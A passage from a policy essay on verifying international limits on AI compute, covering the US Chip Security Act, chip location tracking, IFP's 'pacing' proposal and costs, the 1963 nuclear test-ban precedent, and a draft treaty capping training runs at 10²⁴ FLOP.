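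Barnett argues for starting early because nobody knows where the point of no return is. Nobody can say how many untracked chips are too many, or reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so a government that waits for a clear signal may get it too late. IFP is less sure that the danger is close but reaches a similar conclusion about preparation. It wants measures that cost little or bring other benefits if the risks turn out to be small, and recommends shared hardware for testing and a fully verifiable data centre. Fortune (2026) reported that the lab employees who wrote to Washington in July 2026 also asked for tools to "pace" AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet.

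Chip companies release new designs on a schedule, and a security feature that misses the deadline for one generation has to wait for the next. Starting a month late could therefore delay the feature by a year or more.

Some work can wait without delaying the project. If the new chip takes 32 months and its rule-checking software takes about five, programmers could start the final version in month 27, with better AI agents and perhaps a finished treaty to work from. They would need a rough prototype much earlier, because the chip's circuits have to record whatever the software will check.

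| Job | When to start | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking new chips from the factory | Now | Every month adds chips that someone will have to find later |
| Enclosures and laboratory attacks on them | Now | Physical tests take time that AI can't remove |
| Security requirements for the next chips | Now | Missing a generation costs a year or more |
| A data centre that both sides trust | Now, beginning with the site and hardware | Construction and mutual checks of the chips have to happen in sequence |
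| Sensors for existing servers | Pilots now, mass production once they survive attacks | Faulty devices would be expensive to replace |
| Final rule-checking software | Later, with an early prototype | The treaty will determine the rules, and the work is quick |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of frontier training | Research now, deployment later | Costs are still far too high, and AI may lower them |

Barnett also proposes that governments limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing from large cloud companies instead. This would require no new technology and would keep chips in fewer places, but universities and startups would lose some independence. Scher and Thiergart suggest tax incentives or cheap shared computing to persuade them to move their chips into large data centres, which would be easier to arrange while a few companies still hold most of the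 chips.

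## Political will and technical readiness

Location checks are a good test of whether engineering or politics holds verification back, because they are among the simplest verification methods to engineer. A trusted server times a chip's signed reply, and published estimates of the remaining work range from six months to four years. In May 2025, American lawmakers proposed requiring such checks on exported chips, and they were still negotiating a year and a half later.

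### The Chip Security Act

On 15 May 2025, eight members of the House of Representatives, four from each party, introduced the Chip Security Act. Reuters (2025) reported that it would require companies such as Nvidia to add location-verification technology to their chips before exporting them. One sponsor was Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips. He had told Reuters beforehand that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia had already built much of it into its chips, and independent experts agreed. Foster also wanted a rule to keep unlicensed chips from starting, but the bill left that out.

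Nvidia had the influence to stop bills it disliked. According to Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter, it led a lobbying campaign in late 2025, with White House support, to remove the Gain AI Act from the annual defence package. The bill would have let American companies buy AI chips before Chinese companies could.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Technology and chip trade associations also wanted the technology validated on a global scale before the law took effect. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, called this a Catch-22 because only wide deployment could provide that validation. It also quoted Nvidia as saying that software-based location checks were "technically feasible to develop", a weaker claim than that they already work.

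The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro over alleged smuggling. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) says the case gave the effort new urgency and reports that the bill passed by voice vote, but Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gives the result as 42–0.

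The committee's text sets longer deadlines than the original. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, compares the two versions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The original gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require a security mechanism on exported chips, and the committee's text gives it a year. The department would also have two years, instead of one, to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more to decide whether to require them. The stronger mechanisms might therefore arrive four years after the law, or never. The department could also choose site audits instead of location checks, and the text calls for "periodic" audits rather than surprise audits.

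### What changed in November

Foster gave a different account of Nvidia's view in November. He told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), and Nvidia did not confirm his account. When the magazine asked Nvidia about tracking in October, the company avoided the question of feasibility. It said that the diversion authorities and journalists had found was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has, Infobae reports.

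This is one man's memory of private conversations. But Nvidia had already confirmed that Fleet Intelligence could show which country a chip was in.

The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, then added to the pressure. Megaspeed denies allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months on the case until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to them.

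The government had not even agreed on whether China should have the chips. According to licensing records, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had shipped. In November the department tightened restrictions with a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres.

On 30 November, three days before its chief executive was due to testify in the Senate, Nvidia said that some overseas AI cloud companies would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software so that the Commerce Department could audit them. CBS News reports that the company also promised to check customers' sites after delivery, limit the types and quantities of chips sent abroad, and appoint a chief compliance officer. The software was already a year old, so the timing wasn't due to a new invention.

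On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that leaders needed to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the defence package. Eastland's sources said the bills had changed very little. Also on 3 December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted an advocate who saw up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass. The odds are probably higher now, because Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century. But when Eastland reported the deal on 4 December, the leaders hadn't released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it.

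Reaching that agreement took eighteen and a half months. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had suggested that tracking features could be working in as little as six months, and Avellar and Grunewald had estimated about a year. If the package becomes law this month with the committee's deadline, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to require the checks. Better engineering tools would not have shortened the time Congress spent.

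### Why agreeing with a rival is harder

This evidence is strong for export controls but much weaker for a treaty. Congress can set conditions on American exports without China's agreement, whereas a treaty would require China to accept each check and the United States to accept similar checks at home.

The lawmakers also had a different aim from limiting AI. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said the bill was "about winning the AI Arms Race", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). In the Senate, Elizabeth Warren said that whatever people thought of regulating AI, she had not met a single American who wanted China's military to use American AI against the United States (Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She also favours restraining AI development,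 but she argued that colleagues who disagreed could still support chip controls. A unanimous vote to keep chips away from China is therefore weak evidence of how many of the same people would admit Chinese inspectors to a data centre in Texas.

Export enforcement also has a lower technical standard to meet than treaty verification. Export officials mostly need to catch smugglers, who divert chips for profit and may give up if the checks cost too much to evade, while treaty verifiers have to catch governments.

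The law could still produce records that help verify a future treaty. The committee's text would let the Commerce Department record the location and user of every exported advanced chip, and Rehman wants this to be mandatory, partly to help with verification. But the records would cover only exports, and most of the large AI sites that Epoch AI has located are in the United States.

### China's suspicion of backdoors

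Eleven weeks after the bill was introduced, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chips it sold in China contained backdoors. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors.

The bill's drafters tried to limit the risk. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft would prohibit features that could disable a chip without due process and require the commerce secretary to ensure that the required mechanisms introduced no exploitable weaknesses. A Chinese official has little reason to rely on either protection, because the American government would interpret both. Foster also plans to introduce a stricter bill next year that would require advanced chips to verify their licences before connecting. That would come close to the remote control the Chinese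 regulator feared.

The politics that helped the bill in Washington also damaged its standing in Beijing. During the Nvidia controversy, China's foreign ministry accused Washington of using the crisis as a pretext for a "siege", according to ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*. IFP wants the American government to lead research on verification, but admits that the government's involvement could reduce foreign confidence in the results. Ideally, it would like other governments to take part, or at least see the work, but it thinks speed probably matters more.

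IFP's choice makes sense if the tools are mainly for learning what works. It is riskier for a finished device that China would have to install, since Chinese engineers would have to check every part of a design made by an opponent. The two governments could build and attack prototypes separately, then agree on what a device must do before either built the final version.

### Where engineering holds an agreement back

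Governments may not need new technology to enforce a rule at home. IFP notes that the threat of legal action might be enough, but that limiting only American companies could leave them behind Chinese ones. A reliable international agreement today would probably require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres.

IFP proposes a narrow agreement it calls "pacing." Experts would first decide which automated AI research activities are likely to cause severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company passed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move people and computing power to applications, or to research that makes further automation safer. Other work would continue.

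A verifier could check a complete shutdown with a power meter. But to check a narrow rule, it would have to tell a forbidden research project from a permitted one inside a rival's data centre, without learning the rival's secrets. No current method does this reliably. IFP therefore warns that "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

Its count of 50 specialists and its view that no verification technology is mature suggest a shortage that political support alone can't fix. IFP calls access to advanced AI hardware a major bottleneck to building prototypes, and it names no organisation currently responsible for making sure the tools are ready. It proposes an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI. The consortium would decide what the tools must be able to prove and by when, then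 fund the work.

| Proposal | What it would do | Cost or comparison in IFP's report |
|---|---|---|
| Larger CAISI | Employ 184 people to advise the government and help lead the consortium | At least $84 million a year |
| Shared test hardware | Let teams build prototypes, tamper with them and break them | Hundreds of thousands of dollars for a server, over $3 million for a rack, perhaps tens of millions for an ideal cluster |
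| Small prizes | Pay for solutions to well-defined problems, such as recognising disguised training | No total; a similar contest for zero-knowledge proofs paid out over $4 million |
| Contest with mock agreements | Have teams cheat on one another and try to catch cheats | No total; each team would get a cluster of under 1 MW |
| Verifiable data centre | Show that the separate tools work together | No total |
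| Research by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | Build complete prototypes | No total |
| Research funded by the National Science Foundation | Develop the underlying science | Could use part of $1.5 billion already set aside over ten years for independent research groups |

For scale, IFP cites an estimate from the think tank RAND that a small data centre built to protect AI models from theft would cost $37 million to $50 million. Building a verifiable data centre is a separate project, because its monitoring equipment can give thieves more ways in.

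These are small sums for the AI industry. By Eastland's figures, Nvidia took in $2.4 billion from sales to the Chinese region in the three months to October 2026, so it took in $84 million there in a little over three days. The government could pay for the whole list without a large tax or a new ministry.

Even with funding, the tools would take time to build. The zero-knowledge contest made proofs 2.3 to 11.3 times faster on average, and up to 150 times faster in one category. Proving a fine-tuning step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. An 11-fold speedup would cut that to about 90 times, and a 150-fold speedup to about seven. Researchers would have to repeat or improve on the contest's gains several times before a company could prove a whole frontier training run.

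Ordinary customers might pay for some of the development of verification technology. Harack expects people to want proof of which model is answering them and proof that nobody is copying their data, and he thinks companies and governments could start to provide this with existing technology. That demand could support a verification industry before any treaty exists. But customers won't pay for the hardest part, a system that would withstand the American or Chinese intelligence services, because few of them need one.

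### The employees' letter and the talks with China

In a letter on 28 July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. IFP breaks their case into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would pose serious risks, and building the option to slow it down is a good response. It found that the letter gave no detailed support for any of them. IFP thinks the first claim has some evidence behind it, while the other two rely more on qualitative argument.

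The signers give priority to building the tools. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, have also said publicly that they would support managing the pace of AI. Supporting a tool that doesn't exist yet doesn't commit a company to using it, so these statements are weak evidence that the companies would accept an enforceable limit. They are better evidence that the companies would lend engineers and hardware to a consortium.

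Engineers also need governments to say what the rule is, because adding engineers won't settle which claims to build for. Amodo gives three examples of claims a verifier might check: that some chips are only running finished models, that the model in use has passed agreed tests, and that training follows agreed code and data.

The United States and China could begin to answer it in the AI talks they agreed to in September 2026. IFP suggests that they align their guidelines for managing automated AI research and discuss which verification tools to use and whether to check each other or have a third party check both. It cites a modest precedent, the safety commitments that companies from both countries signed at the Seoul summit in 2024. It also wants other countries with AI institutes involved, because American and Chinese developers both use large numbers of chips abroad.

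The same IFP report recommends tighter export controls. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China and a lead of about eight months in AI models. Stronger controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could widen the computing gap to well over 100-fold and, with other measures, might extend the lead in models to more than two years. IFP expects a longer lead to give American companies time for safety work and American negotiators more leverage.

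The leverage from export controls might bring China to negotiate. It could equally persuade Chinese leaders that inspections are another way to hold their country back, particularly if the inspections use technology that Congress first required to keep chips away from China. An agreement would have to offer China something the controls take away, such as access to chips at monitored sites.

Political support for restricting AI is strong in some places, but much of it has nothing to do with treaties. IFP reports that a large majority of Americans in a Gallup poll opposed an AI data centre in their area. Fourteen states are considering moratoriums, and New York has paused permits for the largest new sites. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters in November's elections said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. After a serious AI accident, a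 government could ban new data centres within weeks, but it could impose and verify a targeted limit on a rival only if the tools already existed.

### Project Vela and the 1963 test ban

IFP and Amodo both recommend copying Project Vela, an American research programme on detecting nuclear tests. Vela began in 1959, although IFP describes it as a project to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 treaty that banned some of those tests.

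Negotiators began talks on a nuclear test ban in Geneva in 1958. They soon ran into a problem because seismometers couldn't reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The US Vela program funded better seismology and satellites that could detect explosions in space. The talks created the need for this research before the US or the Soviet Union had agreed to stop testing for good.

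The technical uncertainty became a political dispute over inspections. If instruments left many suspicious tremors unexplained, inspectors would have to visit the sites. By early 1963 the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. Better seismometers could narrow that gap by leaving fewer tremors unexplained, but they couldn't make the Soviet government comfortable with foreign inspectors.

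The governments avoided the dispute by banning only tests that each side could monitor from outside the other's territory. In August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests and included no inspections. The signatories did not wait for all the monitoring equipment to be in place. The United States launched the first Vela satellites in October, a week after the treaty took effect.

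Amodo also mentions the Joint Verification Experiment, which came out of a later treaty. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but American officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough, and the treaty did not take effect until 1990. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion. Better relations made the visits possible, and the measurements made it easier to ratify the treaty.

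Political will and technical readiness affect each other. The prospect of an agreement brought money for research, and the limits of that research shaped what governments were willing to sign. An AI treaty could likewise start with the large data centres that satellites can already see and leave small clusters for later.

An AI agreement that covered only visible data centres would be a worse compromise than the 1963 test ban, which allowed underground nuclear tests. Underground tests kept most of the fallout out of the air, and fallout was one of the public's main reasons for wanting a ban. But a model trained in a hidden cluster could be as dangerous as one trained in a visible data centre. Even the nuclear exception was large, as the United States and the Soviet Union went on to test hundreds of weapons underground after 1963.

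The connection also changes the value of faster engineering. Suppose the tools take three years to build and AI could halve that time. The table shows when an agreement could begin in three cases.

| When governments act | Tools take 3 years | Tools take 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| They will be willing in 2 years, and engineers start now | Year 3 | Year 2 |
| They will be willing in 2 years, and engineers start only then | Year 5 | Year 3.5 |
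| They become willing a year after they see the tools work, and engineers start now | Year 4 | Year 2.5 |

In the top row, governments would not be ready until year 2, so AI that built the tools in a week would save no more time than AI that took 18 months. In the bottom row, faster engineering also leads governments to decide sooner, which is the more hopeful case for builders. The Chip Security Act seems closer to the top row. Nvidia's software was on sale for months while Congress argued, and criminal cases appear to have influenced lawmakers more than any demonstration of the technology.

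### A treaty that relies on access

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues give the clearest statement that politics is the obstacle. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets out the draft treaty Scher described in his talk. They believe their proposal would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments implemented it today, but say the political will to do so doesn't yet exist.

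Their treaty would begin with a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site, whereas Scher gave a limit of eight in his talk. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under the assumptions in the earlier table of hidden clusters, they would need about three years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

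The proposal can do without most of the missing tools because owners would initially have to give inspectors continuous physical access to their chips. The coalition would later develop tamper-resistant mechanisms to reduce the number of inspections. The rule is also easier to check than IFP's, since inspectors would mainly need to tell whether chips were running existing models or training new ones, rather than which of two research projects a company was pursuing. The treaty would also restrict some AI research, which would be much harder to verify.

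| Arrangement | What somebody has to check | What is mainly missing |
|---|---|---|
| American location checks on exported chips | Whether a chip has left its approved country | A law, which Congress has yet to pass |
| Shutdown of AI data centres | Whether the power is off | Governments willing to lose the use of the chips |
| The treaty from Scher and colleagues | Whether chips are training a model above the limit | Governments willing to admit inspectors and restrict research |
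| Targeted pacing, as IFP proposes | Whether chips are doing a particular kind of AI research | An agreed rule, and tools that can check it without exposing secrets |

IFP and Scher's group can therefore both be right. Governments that will accept foreign inspectors and a broad ban need little new technology. Governments that want secrecy and continued AI progress need a lot, so engineering is a larger part of the obstacle for them.

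Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of their version of the treaty. Countries would give up benefits from more capable AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also see some risk that governments would abuse the system, though less than on the present course. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable, and many experts put the danger at about that level. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.1%, or that safety research will keep up, would probably think the treaty gives up too much. Most of the disagreement about political will comes from these different views of the risk, which better sensors wouldn't resolve.

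Scher and colleagues' claim that the technical means are sufficient needs some qualification, because a small hidden cluster could still break the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. To find such clusters, they would rely on a combination of intelligence agencies, whistleblowers, power records, supply-chain tracking and surprise inspections. They also set the limit low enough that a small violation might not be a disaster. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit. A violator would need to go well beyond the limit to train something more capable than existing models, unless it had much better algorithms.

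By one estimate, a US pause without China might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a pact binding only the two countries might last a couple of years. The same source describes a staged version in which governments would build up to the full agreement and could start with measures that need less trust.

Waiting for political will also makes the engineering harder. Scher and colleagues expect that later AI models trained at their proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP will be more capable than today's, perhaps much more. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train now could be trained within that limit in a little over four years. Their proposed restrictions on research are meant to slow this, but would begin only when governments signed an agreement.
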